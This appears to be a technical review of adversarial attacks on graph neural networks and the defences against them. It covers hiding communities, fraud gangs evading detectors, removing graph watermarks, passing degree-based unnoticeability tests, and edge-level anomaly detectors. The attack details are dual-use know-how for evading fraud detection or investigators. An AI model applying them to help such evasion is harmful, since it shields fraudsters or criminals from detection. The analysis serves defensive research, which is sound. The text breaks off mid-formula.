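A GNN can still recognise a group by its members' features after the group has rewired its edges. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, studied when this happens. They assume a network's operator wants to hide one community from an outsider's GNN. They tested mainly on DMoN, a GCN that learns to divide a graph into communities with high modularity. They chose it partly because an earlier comparison had found it the hardest to mislead.

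They first applied ordinary DICE to artificial networks of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 25. They varied the share of edges that ran between communities from 1% to 50%, and the distance between the communities' average features. DICE hid communities best when many edges already ran between them and their features overlapped. Using more of the budget for edge deletions generally helped, whereas attacks on node classifiers usually gain more from additions.

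Manatova and colleagues trained a model to predict the two concealment scores, spread and blending, from nine properties of the original community to find out which properties mattered most. The ratio of external to internal edges accounted for 49% of the total importance for spread and 45% for blending. The distance between the community's average features and those of other communities accounted for 37% and 33%, respectively. Size and centrality added little. The model explained only 55% of the variation in spread and 69% of the variation in blending.

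Their method, FCom-DICE, acts on both properties:

1. Delete randomly chosen edges inside the community, as DICE does.
2. Pick a random member and find the other community whose average features are most like that member's.
3. Link the member to a random node in that community.
4. Replace the member's features with that community's average, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The published formula for step 2 selects the community at the greatest distance, which contradicts the text. This is probably a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the results come from a different method than the one described in the text.

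When only 1% of edges ran between communities, FCom-DICE improved the spread score by more than 2,000% over DICE at some feature distances and the blending score by more than 500%. These percentages exaggerate the change in concealment because DICE's scores were close to zero there, and even an increase from 0.001 to 0.021 would be 2,000%. When features overlapped heavily and half the edges already crossed between communities, the gains were only about 8% for spread and 2% for blending.

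The comparison also favours FCom-DICE because the budget counts only edges. FCom-DICE can rewrite a member's features with every edge it adds, while DICE cannot change features. Manatova and colleagues acknowledge that the budget does not count these feature changes. A version that chose edges by feature similarity but left the features unchanged would show how much the choice of edges contributes.

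On real networks, the gains against DMoN were largest for a network of Wikipedia pages, moderate for Bitcoin transactions and mostly small for Facebook. The gains against two other GNNs were small and sometimes negative. Those models often put nearly all nodes in one community, so an attack could do little more to hide a community.

Manatova and colleagues also checked whether the edits were unnoticeable. The degree distribution stayed within Nettack's tolerance as long as the edits numbered no more than 15% of the community's internal edges. For the features, they tested whether the edited set still looked like a sample from the process that generated the original. When communities had very distinct features, changing 21 to 30 nodes out of 1,000 was enough for the test to reject the edited set about half the time.

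For a large community, these two limits conflict. A community of 100 nodes with an average degree of 25 and few outside links has about 1,250 internal edges. Fifteen per cent of that is about 190 edits, only 1.5% of the network's edges. If half are additions at randomly chosen members, they rewrite the features of about 60 members, far more than the feature test allows. An operator could avoid this by changing fewer features, but would lose some of the advantage over DICE.

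### Fraud gangs that attack a classifier

A group can also attack without trying to hide that it is a group. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, AAAI 2025) presents an attack in which colluding fraudsters try to make a GNN classify them as honest. The gang creates new nodes, such as fake accounts or reviews, and chooses their features and edges. It doesn't change existing edges, since that would usually require privileged access. This is an evasion attack on a node classifier, and it succeeds if the classifier labels the gang's members as honest, even if they still form an obvious community.

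The attack, MonTi, generates all the new nodes together so that their features and edges can depend on one another. Choi and colleagues tested it on fake news, Yelp reviews and medical insurance claims, using gangs drawn from metadata or known relations. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraud nodes that three specialised fraud detectors misclassified before and after the attack. The attacker trained on an ordinary GCN and had no access to these detectors.

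| Detector | Fake news | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The attack's effectiveness depends on the data. It defeated two of the detectors almost completely on fake news but barely affected them on insurance claims.

Attacks by larger gangs raised the error rate more. On fake news, CARE-GNN's error rate rose from 48% to 59% for gangs with at most ten nodes, counting members and their direct neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for gangs with more than 1,000. However, larger gangs could also add more nodes, up to a cap, while the smallest could add only one. The experiment therefore does not show whether size helps when gangs can add the same number of nodes.

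Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should examine how the nodes around a suspect divide into groups, instead of judging each node separately. A gang might respond by using MonTi to pass as honest and an attack like DICE to avoid looking like a group. None of these studies tests that combination.

### Privacy and policing

One reason to hide communities is that a partition of the network can reveal sensitive information. Waniek and colleagues point to earlier work that inferred private information about Facebook users from the network's structure and other users' attributes. They argue that people living under authoritarian governments are unlikely to get effective legal protection, so activists may need to hide their groups themselves. *Fine-grained mutation operators for community hiding using genetic algorithms* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also presents community hiding as a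 defence against the exposure of sensitive relationships. Manatova and colleagues add that communities in critical infrastructure may reveal which assets depend on one another and so help someone plan an attack.

The case against hiding communities is that investigators use the same partitions to find criminals. Li and colleagues give the example of two suspects in a money-laundering community. If police expose one, the other comes under suspicion too, but deleting a single edge can move one of them into a community of users with good credit. Waniek and colleagues used the networks behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2004 Madrid train bombings as test cases. With a related method for hiding individuals, they could disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position in the 11 September network by changing very few links. They argue that security agencies need to understand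 such methods to recognise them.

The choice of algorithm cannot settle this conflict, because DICE works the same way for activists and for terrorists. Much depends on who edits the network. An operator who hides a community in a published copy can keep the original and show it to investigators who have a warrant. If a group rewires its own friendships, an unedited original may not exist. But an operator can also choose which groups to protect, so relying on one does little for activists who fear the operator or the government that can compel it.

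### Removing a watermark

Someone who leaks a network may want to hide a signature in it. The owner of a sensitive graph can give each recipient a slightly different copy, with a secret pattern of edges among a few dozen nodes. If a copy leaks, this watermark identifies the leaker. Nemecek, Yilmaz and Ayday (2025), in *Cluster-Aware Attacks on Graph Watermarks*, asked whether a leaker could use communities to avoid being identified. The leaker does not know where the watermark is and has only one copy of the graph. After partitioning it, the leaker follows one of two strategies:

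- Add edges inside communities and remove edges between them.
- Remove edges inside communities and add edges between them, as DICE does.

To identify the leaker, the owner counts the edges between nodes of each pair of degrees and looks for the recipient's copy whose counts best match the leaked graph's. Nemecek and colleagues used this method because editing as few as 1% of edges can stop the owner from finding the exact pattern. They simulated ten recipients and ran 30 trials at each budget.

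In the reported experiments, community-guided edits lowered identification accuracy by up to 80% more than random edits at the same budget on a sparse network of LastFM users, with an average degree of 7. On a dense Facebook network with an average degree of 44, community-guided edits were only slightly better at small budgets, and every method soon brought accuracy close to zero. The advantage therefore depends heavily on the graph, but two graphs are too few to show that density is the reason.

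The first strategy was more effective on LastFM, although it makes communities more distinct. Removing edges between communities should usually raise modularity as Nemecek and colleagues define it, and does so in the graph of two triangles, although they say it flattens modularity. A more likely explanation for the strategy's effectiveness is that the attack picks a community at random before adding an edge inside it, so small communities receive far more new edges per node than large ones. This distorts the degree counts that the owner relies on. An experiment could test this explanation by picking small groups of nodes in the same way but ignoring the partition.

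To remedy this, Nemecek and colleagues spread the watermark across communities, taking one node from each until they had enough. The owner finds the communities with Leiden at a setting the leaker does not know. This improved identification by up to 60% on Facebook. Results were mixed on LastFM, where the new watermark did worse than the original against one version of the second strategy.

Nemecek and colleagues showed that edits guided by a partition can have very different effects from random edits at the same budget. They did not attack a GNN, so their results don't measure how much community-guided edits would harm one. The strategy that worked best against the watermark would probably do little harm to a GCN on a homophilous graph, and might even help it, because most of the added edges would join nodes with the same label.

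## What a test on the whole graph can see of local edits

Researchers who attack GNNs often compare a statistic of the whole graph before and after the attack to check whether their edits would be noticed. If only a few of several thousand nodes change, the statistic hardly changes, even if the edits do a lot of harm nearby. An attacker who stays inside one small community can therefore pass this check. Structack, which spreads its edges over hundreds of nodes, fails it sooner than most attacks.

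### Where local edits can lie

Nettack's direct attack edits only the target's own edges. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments, its influencer attack edits only edges at five randomly chosen nodes near the target. Both attacks can add edges to nodes anywhere in the graph, so adding ten edges at one target also changes the degrees of ten other nodes, which may be far apart.

A stricter rule keeps both endpoints of every edited edge inside one region, such as the target's k-hop neighbourhood (as in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*) or a single community.

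Other studies limit the number of edits at each node. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gives the attacker a global budget for the whole graph and a local budget for the edges added and deleted at each node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) still uses both. According to *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), the local budget is needed because without one an attacker can usually replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes, which may change their correct labels. In that paper, a GNN trained to withstand attacks without a local budget learned to ignore the graph almost completely.

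A cap on edits per node forces edits to spread across more nodes, but does not confine them to any region. Structack satisfies a cap of one edit per node, so its 253 edits on Cora touch 506 nodes. With a cap of five, the same number of edits could fit on 102 nodes. Spreading makes an attack easier to detect if the test depends on how many nodes have changed.

### Unnoticeable and detectable edits

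An attack can count as unnoticeable because it keeps a chosen statistic within its tolerance, and still be detectable, meaning that a stated detector finds it at a stated false-alarm rate. Suppose an attacker links a paper on genetics to one on neural networks. Each paper's degree rises by one, which no test on the degrees of a large graph would pick up, but a detector that compares the words in the two papers might flag the edge. Claims that an attack is unnoticeable usually rest on a statistic chosen by the attack's designers, whereas a defender can use any detector, including ones that examine single edges or neighbourhoods.

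### Nettack's test on degrees

Zügner and colleagues argue that a limit on the number of edits may not be enough, because a large budget could still produce an unrealistic graph. That is why Nettack also has to preserve the degree distribution. In many networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). The test works as follows:

1. List the degrees of all nodes with at least d_min edges, once for the clean graph and once for the edited one.
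2. Estimate α for each list, and for the two lists pooled, as 1 + n/Σ ln(dᵢ/(d_min − ½)), where n is the length of the list.
3. Compute the log-likelihood ℓ of each list, which measures how well a power law with the estimated α fits it.
4. Compute Λ = 2[ℓ(clean) + ℓ(edited) − ℓ(pooled)], and allow the edit only if Λ is below 0.004.

Λ is close to zero when one power law fits both lists almost as well as two separate ones. A conventional test at the 5% level would reject a single power law only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose a threshold so low that two lists drawn from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. They reasoned that someone who suspects an attack would worry more about missing a manipulated graph than about false alarms. They could not easily calculate the chance of a miss, but it falls as the chance of a false alarm rises.

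For small changes, Λ is approximately nε²/2, where ε is the relative change in the average of ln(dᵢ/(d_min − ½)). The strict threshold therefore allows a shift about 31 times smaller than the conventional one. In a graph with 2,000 nodes above the minimum degree and α = 2.5, an attacker could add four edges between nodes that have three edges each, and the fifth would fail. The conventional threshold would allow about 140. (The published formula for the log-likelihood adds the logarithms of the degrees where a power law requires subtracting them, probably a misprint. These figures use the standard form.)

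The test is strict about edits that all push degrees in the same direction. But it depends only on an average, so a deletion can cancel an addition and let the attacker continue. Λ also doesn't depend on how close together the edits are.

### Structack's tests on degrees and clustering

Hussain and colleagues used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which does not assume a power law. For every degree d, it compares the share of nodes with at most d edges in the clean and edited graphs. The KS statistic D is the largest difference. Suppose 30 of 100 nodes have a single edge and ten of those gain a second. The share of nodes with at most one edge falls from 30% to 20%, so D is 0.10. For two samples of n values each, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n), which is 0.19 here, so the test would not flag this edit.

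They ran the same test on the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are joined by an edge. In the graph of two joined triangles, it is 1/3 at each end of the connecting edge and 1 at the other four nodes. Hussain and colleagues expected Structack to change both distributions, because it picks nodes with few edges and links pairs that probably have few neighbours in common. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) found that the clustering coefficient fell as Metattack's perturbation rate rose from 0 to 25%.

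An attack counted as unnoticeable if it passed both tests. Hussain and colleagues tried 13 perturbation rates between 0.1% and 20%. The table shows the highest rate, as a percentage of edges, at which each attack passed.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Political blogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DICE | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Metattack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | did not finish |
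| MinMax | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| PGD | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Structack (degree and communities) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Structack (betweenness and Katz) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The community-guided version of Structack passed the test only up to a perturbation rate of between 0.2% and 1%, while PGD passed at rates up to 10% on two graphs. Metattack was nearly as easy to detect as Structack. On Pubmed, no attack passed at a rate above 1%.

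When Structack selected nodes by degree or PageRank, its highest unnoticed rate on each graph was the same whether it linked them by community, distance or Katz similarity, so using the partition did not make the attack easier to detect. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the choice of nodes matters more than the choice of links.

They measured Structack's effect on accuracy only at a rate of 5%, which is 5 to 25 times the highest rate at which the community-guided version passed. These tests would therefore have easily detected the attack on the political blogs, where Structack reduced accuracy more than any other attack. How much it reduces accuracy at 0.2% is unknown.

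### How many nodes can change

A short calculation accounts for these rates. If edits change the degrees of t out of n nodes, the share of nodes with at most d edges moves by at most t/n, whatever d is. D therefore cannot exceed t/n, and the attack passes as long as

t/n ≤ 1.36√(2/n), or t ≤ 1.92√n

On Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, the limit is 95 nodes. Each edge that Structack adds changes two nodes. At a rate of 0.75%, the attack adds 38 edges and changes 76 nodes, which is within the limit. At 1%, the next rate tested, it adds 50 edges and changes 100 nodes, and it failed. The results on the other four graphs also fit this pattern.

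| Graph | Nodes | Limit | Nodes changed at the highest rate that passed | Nodes changed at the next rate, which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 88 | 72 | 182 |
| Cora | 2,485 | 95 | 76 | 100 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 101 | 78 | 118 |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 67 | 66 | 100 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 269 | 264 | 354 |

An attack below the limit is guaranteed to pass the degree test, but one above it may also pass if the changed nodes have different degrees. Structack is close to the worst case because it picks the nodes with the fewest edges. If they all have one edge and gain a second, the share of nodes with at most one edge falls by the full t/n. Random additions affect nodes of many different degrees, so the share of nodes at or below any given degree changes less. On Cora, random additions passed the test with 126 edges and up to 252 changed nodes.

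The clustering test probably contributed little to Structack's failures. A new edge changes the clustering coefficient only at its two ends and at any neighbours they share. A node with a single edge has a coefficient of 0, which stays at 0 if the node gains an edge to a node that has no edge to its existing neighbour.

### Rewiring a whole community

Any edits inside a small enough community will therefore pass the degree test. On Cora, an attacker could delete every edge inside a community of up to 95 nodes, or link all its members to one another, and still pass. The clustering test has the same limit on changed nodes, but an outside node that neighbours both ends of an edited edge also counts as changed, so the guarantee covers somewhat smaller communities.

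The limit grows with the square root of the graph's size. In a network of a million nodes, an attacker could rewire a community of 1,920 members, only 0.2% of the network. Edges that leave the community also change the degrees of nodes outside it, but the attacker can reuse the same outside node, so linking 50 members to one outsider changes the degrees of 51 nodes.

Staying within the limit also restricts the damage. On Cora, 95 nodes are less than 4% of the graph, so an attack that made a model misclassify only those nodes would lower accuracy by less than four percentage points. Nearby nodes may also be misclassified, and a poisoning attack can do wider harm by changing the model's weights. Even so, the test constrains attacks on overall accuracy more than attacks on one person or group.

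A defender can respond by testing each community separately. In a graph of 1,000 nodes split into 20 communities of 50, the test on the whole graph has a limit of 60 nodes, so an attacker can rewire any one community completely without exceeding it. A test on that community's 50 nodes alone has a limit of 1.92√50, or 13.6, so it reports a difference if 14 members with the same degree all gain an edge.

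Running 20 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the tests were independent and each had its nominal error rate. The usual correction divides 5% by 20 and tests each community at 0.25%. The factor of 1.36 then rises to about 1.83, and a community fails the test after 19 changed nodes instead of 14, which is still far fewer than 60.

The attacker might spread the edits, changing 13 nodes in every community to stay below even the uncorrected limit. But this would change 260 nodes in total, well above the limit for the whole graph, so the two tests work best together. However, the defender needs a partition computed before the attack, because the edits may change which communities an algorithm finds.

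### The need for a clean copy

These limits assume a 5% false-alarm rate, but comparing a graph with an edited copy of itself violates the assumptions behind that rate. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in a paper on calculating the KS test's exact significance, define the test for two independent samples. Here both samples come from the same nodes. Without an attack, D is exactly zero, so the false-alarm rate is 0% instead of 5%.

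The KS test also ignores most of the information in a clean copy of the graph. A sign test compares each node with the same node in the clean copy and counts how many gained edges and how many lost them. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed nodes that all gained edges would be significant at the 5% level. On Cora, 95 nodes can change without the KS test detecting it.

Degrees are whole numbers, so many nodes have the same one, and the usual KS threshold is exact only for data without ties. With ties it tends to be too lenient. For such data, the statistics text *Comparison of two distributions* recommends a permutation test, which reshuffles the pooled values many times to see how large D gets by chance. The KS test is also less sensitive in the tails of a distribution, where a graph's hubs lie. Dimitrova and colleagues describe the Kuiper test, which adds the largest positive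 and largest negative differences and is more evenly sensitive across the distribution. It would not detect local edits any better, because changing t nodes also moves its statistic by at most t/n, and its threshold is at least as high.

The most serious objection is that a defender rarely has a clean copy of the graph. A defender who had one could find every edit by comparing the two edge lists, without any statistics. A defender with only an older version has to allow for ordinary growth, and Cora would fail the test if a hundred papers each gained a second citation link, even without an attack. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is impractical for networks that keep changing, and suggest using models of graph growth or data with timestamps. Their rates are therefore better evidence of how much each attack changes a graph than of whether a defender would find the attack.

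### Attackers who adjust to the test

Edits do not have to be local to pass these tests. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who knows which test the defender will use. They examined both of Hussain and colleagues' KS tests, the likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and a KS test on how similar each node's features are to its neighbours'.

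The attacker first runs PGD with four times the real budget to get a list of candidate edges. It then adds edges from the list one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the test statistic least, until the real budget runs out. On Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of edges, this lowered the test statistics by 64% to 100% compared with ordinary PGD. It reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points, and slightly increased that effect when the attacker adapted to the clustering test or the likelihood-ratio test.

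In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues increased the number of edits until each test gave a significant result. None did until the attacker had added more than 10% of Cora's original number of edges. The likelihood-ratio test used the conventional 5% level, so its result does not show that the same attack would pass Nettack's much stricter threshold.

Structack's low rates therefore reflect its simple way of choosing nodes, which an attacker could change. Hussain and colleagues expect that choosing nodes more carefully would make Structack harder to notice, though it might then do less damage. The reduction could be considerable on citation networks, where most of the benefit over random additions came from choosing low-degree nodes.

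### Modularity as a check

A defender can't reliably detect community-guided attacks by watching for a fall in modularity, even though these attacks often add edges between communities. The table shows why, using a graph of two joined triangles and giving the modularity of the partition into triangles after different edits.

| Edit | Q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Add a second edge between the triangles | 0.25 |
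| Delete the edge between the triangles | 0.5 |
| Delete an edge inside one triangle | 0.32 |
| Replace the connecting edge with one between two other nodes, one from each triangle | 0.357 |

Deleting the connecting edge raises modularity (Q), so a defender who checked only for a drop in Q would miss the deletion. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem in artificial networks with strong communities. Merging large communities or splitting a small one tended to lower modularity, but merging small communities or splitting a large one tended to raise it.

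Replacing the connecting edge does not change the modularity Q. For a fixed partition, Q depends only on the number of edges inside each community and the total degree of its members. An attacker can therefore rearrange edges inside a community, or between the same two communities, without changing Q, as long as the number of edges stays the same. If a community contains several classes, such a rearrangement could still mislead a GNN.

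A few edits also have little effect on modularity in a large graph, even if every edited edge is between communities. By McDiarmid and Skerman's bound, the 38 edges that Structack can add to Cora without failing the KS tests change the maximum modularity by less than 0.015.

A defender could look at the communities themselves instead of the score. *Devil's Hand* (2025) presents an attack on graph learning systems in which users add noise to their data before sharing it. The paper reports running a community detection algorithm to look for nodes that the attack had isolated or moved to the wrong community, and finding no noticeable anomalies.

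### Keeping degrees unchanged: Blackknife

An attack that leaves every node's degree unchanged will pass any test that only compares degrees. *RobustECD* describes an earlier method, Q-Attack, that rewires edges in this way, using modularity to guide its search for edits that mislead community detection. In the two-triangle graph, an attacker can delete the edge in each triangle that does not touch the connecting edge, then add two edges between the triangles, each joining an endpoint of one deleted edge to an endpoint of the other. Every node keeps its degree, so Nettack's test and the KS test on degrees detect no change. But the modularity of the partition into triangles falls from 0.357 to 0.07, and every clustering coefficient falls to 0.

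*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) uses a similar idea against node classifiers, but without communities. It attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges, such as papers, authors and the links between them. For each edge it deletes at the target, it adds another of the same type, so the target keeps its number of edges of each type and therefore its total degree.

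This evasion attack uses little information. The attacker knows the targets' edges and true labels, and the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited set of possible new neighbours, but never queries the victim model. The attacker trains a surrogate model on this partial data and uses gradients to choose which edges to swap. Two penalties discourage conspicuous changes. One applies when a new neighbour's features resemble the target's less than the old neighbour's did, and the other when a small classifier can distinguish the rewired surroundings from clean ones.

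Gao and colleagues tested Blackknife on networks of papers (ACM), films (IMDB) and authors (DBLP), against five victim models. With one exchanged pair of edges per target, it changed 24% to 58% of correct predictions to wrong ones, depending on the graph and the model. With three pairs, the range was 54% to 84%. It had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with three other attacks that were allowed the same number of individual edits. The main exception was SeHGNN on ACM, where a rival attack reached 95% and Blackknife 76%. Against another model, HGT, choosing the exchanges by gradient rather than at random raised the success rate by 24 to 53 percentage points.

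The targets' degree distribution stayed identical to the original, while the other attacks shifted it. At this budget, though, an attack would hardly need to preserve degrees to pass a test on the whole graph. Gao and colleagues attacked one target at a time and undid the edits before attacking the next. Three exchanges change the degrees of at most six other nodes, and a KS test on all 11,252 nodes of the ACM graph would allow changes to about 200. Keeping degrees fixed matters more if a defender examines the targets themselves or the attacker edits hundreds of targets at once.

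Gao and colleagues also tested three defences that do not rely on degrees. The first deletes added edges between dissimilar nodes, the second is a separately trained classifier that looks for rewired surroundings, and the third is RoHe, a model designed to resist attacks. The table shows Blackknife's success rates in per cent, with three exchanged pairs. The first three columns are for HGT.

| Graph | No defence | Deleting dissimilar edges | Classifier | RoHe |
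|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 84 | 83 | 65 | 69 |
| DBLP | 69 | 68 | 51 | 61 |
| IMDB | 63 | 54 | 45 | 66 |

Deleting dissimilar edges barely helped on two of the graphs. The similarity cut-off was set so that 5% of genuine edges fell below it, so a defender who applied it to every edge would also delete roughly that share of genuine edges. The classifier reduced the attack's success by 18 to 20 percentage points on all three graphs, even though every target's degree was unchanged. Gao and colleagues do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many untouched nodes a defender would have to investigate.

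## Detectors that examine single edges, neighbourhoods and communities

A test on the whole graph misses local edits because they change only a tiny share of its nodes. A detector that scores each edge or neighbourhood separately avoids this problem. It also needs no clean copy of the graph, because it compares each one with the rest of the edited graph. Its main difficulty is that unedited graphs also contain unusual edges, many of them between communities.

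Deleted edges are much harder to find than added ones. A deleted edge is no longer in the graph to be scored, so the defender has to search every unlinked pair of nodes. Kipf and Welling's version of Cora has 5,429 edges and about 3.66 million unlinked pairs. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 54 false alarms among the edges and 36,600 among the unlinked pairs. Most detectors therefore look only for added edges.

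### Features that two nodes share

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that attacks on GCNs tend to link a target to nodes with different features. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper that had three citation links. It deleted a link to a fairly similar paper and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

Their defence measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features both nodes have divided by the number at least one has. Two papers with 20 words each score 0 if they share no words and 1/39, or about 0.03, if they share one. Before training, the defence deletes every edge with a score of 0.

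Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation networks. After Nettack, the filter raised the number of these nodes that a GCN classified correctly from one to 24 on Cora-ML and from one to 31 on Citeseer. It changed accuracy on the clean graphs by at most 0.2 percentage points. These results show that the filter helps the classifier, but Wu and colleagues did not report what share of the added edges it removed or how many original edges it deleted.

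Although the filter does not use communities, it is more likely to remove an edge between them, because such an edge more often joins papers on different topics, which share fewer words. If every paper used 20 of Cora's 1,433 words at random, 75% of pairs would have no word in common. The filter could therefore remove most of the edges that an attacker chose from a partition without looking at the features. Some words appear in many real papers, so the filter would probably remove fewer edges in practice. It would usually keep an added edge within a community, because papers on the same topic share vocabulary.

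An attacker who can read the features needs only one word shared by two nodes to get an edge between them past the filter. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapts Nettack to consider only edges the filter would keep. Blackknife's penalty on dissimilar neighbours similarly helps it get past the filter.

The filter cannot work on the network of political blogs, where Structack did the most damage, because the blogs have no features. Researchers usually make up for this by giving each blog a unique feature, but then no two blogs share a feature, so the filter would delete every edge.

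### Predicted edge likelihood

A link predictor estimates how likely an edge is, given the rest of the graph, and a defender can treat the least likely edges as suspicious. One simple version uses Katz similarity, which counts the walks between two nodes and gives shorter walks more weight. In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, a two-step walk through the third corner also connects the ends of every edge inside a triangle, but no two-step walk connects the ends of the joining edge. If long walks count for little, the joining edge is therefore the most suspicious, even though no attacker added it.

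The version of Structack that links nodes by Katz similarity is designed to pick the pairs that this detector scores as most suspicious. The community-guided version probably also picks many pairs of this kind, since it prioritises communities with few edges between them. An edge added inside a dense community would look normal.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, combined several detectors:

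- A link predictor uses simple graph statistics and a GCN to score each edge.
- A generative model learns to rebuild small pieces of the graph edge by edge, and treats edges it would rarely produce as suspicious. Each piece is one node's two-hop neighbourhood, so few pieces contain an added edge. The model runs once on all the edges and once after the link predictor has removed the most suspicious half.
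- An outlier detector looks for edges whose ends have an unusual mix of classes among their neighbours. It uses predicted classes, because the defender knows few of the true ones.

The third detector, an outlier detector, addresses a weakness of the other two. If an attacker links a node that has three neighbours in class 1 to one node in class 2, the new edge stands out. If the attacker adds three such edges, each makes the others look more normal, but the node now has an unusual mix of neighbours, which the outlier detector can detect. EDoG uses this detector only when the two ends of an edge have more than six edges in total.

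Xu and colleagues tested EDoG on Cora, Citeseer and a company's network of 719 transaction rules, using only attacks that added edges. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen added edge as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the three graphs.

| Attack | Katz similarity | EDoG |
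|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Several edges at the target | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Several edges elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Metattack, 5% more edges | 0.70 | 0.73 |

EDoG's average AUC exceeds 0.8 against only two of the four attacks, although the abstract reports that it does so against all four. For a single added edge, EDoG is hardly better than counting walks. Its AUC also varies widely between graphs. Against Metattack, it scored 0.97 on the transaction rules, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, the last of which is almost the same as guessing.

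Xu and colleagues also added random edges. They report that EDoG mostly did not flag these edges, while the simpler detectors flagged them as malicious. They consider this an advantage of EDoG, but it might be a disadvantage against Structack, which chooses its edges without a model. They did not test edges chosen from a partition.

Lee and colleagues designed T-SHIELD, a defence for temporal graphs. While a temporal GNN trains, T-SHIELD filters out edges whose likelihood, as estimated by the GNN itself, falls below a threshold. The threshold starts low, because early predictions are unreliable, and rises during training. T-SHIELD also penalises sudden changes in a node's representation, which limits the harm from false edges that the filter misses.

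The table shows TGN's MRR after T-SPEAR added 30% more edges, along with the filter's AUC. UCI is a network from an online community.

| Dataset | No attack | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR with T-SHIELD | AUC of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 0.864 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 0.674 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 0.620 |

The filter relies on TGN's link predictions, so it makes sense that it worked best where TGN predicted links best. On UCI, TGN scored slightly higher with both the attack and the defence than with neither, so some of the improvement there may come from leaving out unhelpful genuine edges.

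### Agreement between a node and its neighbours

A detector can also compare a node with all its neighbours together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the homophily of node u as

h_u = cos(X_u, r_u), with r_u = Σⱼ Xⱼ/√(dⱼd_u)

X_u contains the node's features, r_u is a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and dⱼ and d_u are degrees. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

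Suppose papers on topic A have the features (1, 0), papers on topic B have (0, 1), and all of a paper's neighbours have the same degree. A paper on A with three neighbours on A has a homophily of 1. Adding one link to topic B lowers this to 0.95, and adding three lowers it to 0.71. If the paper has 20 neighbours on A, one added link lowers its homophily only to 0.999. The Jaccard index of each added edge is 0 in every case. Comparing a node with all its neighbours is therefore a poor way to find a single adversarial edge at a well-connected node, but it works better as adversarial edges accumulate. If a paper's only link is to its own topic, one added link to the other topic lowers its homophily from 1 to 0.71, so the comparison may work well against Structack, which targets nodes with few edges.

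Adding an edge between communities lowers homophily only if the nodes it connects have different features. Adding an edge within a community usually leaves homophily high, unless the community contains several topics.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied attackers who add new nodes, such as fake accounts, and choose their features. As these features were optimised to do more damage, the new nodes became less like their targets. This changed the distribution of homophily greatly, while attacks that edited existing edges changed it only slightly. Homophily is therefore a better warning sign of fake nodes than of a few edges between communities.

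They then rewarded the attacker for keeping homophily high. On Cora, the most accurate homophily-based defence reached 83.4% after one injection attack and 47.2% after the version that preserved homophily. A model that ignored the links reached 61.8%, so the defender would have done better without the graph in that case. On a network of computer products, the same change lowered accuracy less, from 85.2% to 75.1%. Preserving homophily slightly reduced the harm to models that had no defence.

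### The density of a neighbourhood

*OddBall* (Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, 2010) introduced a detector that needs no node features. For each node, it counts the nodes, N, and edges, E, in the subgraph containing the node, its neighbours and all the edges among them. In many networks, E grows roughly as a power of N, with an exponent between 1 and 2. OddBall fits this relationship across all the nodes and looks for those far from it. A neighbourhood with too many edges resembles a clique, and one with too few resembles a star, in which the neighbours have no edges to one another.

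Zhu, Lai and colleagues, in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, give the anomaly score as

score = [max(E, Ê)/min(E, Ê)] × ln(|E − Ê| + 1)

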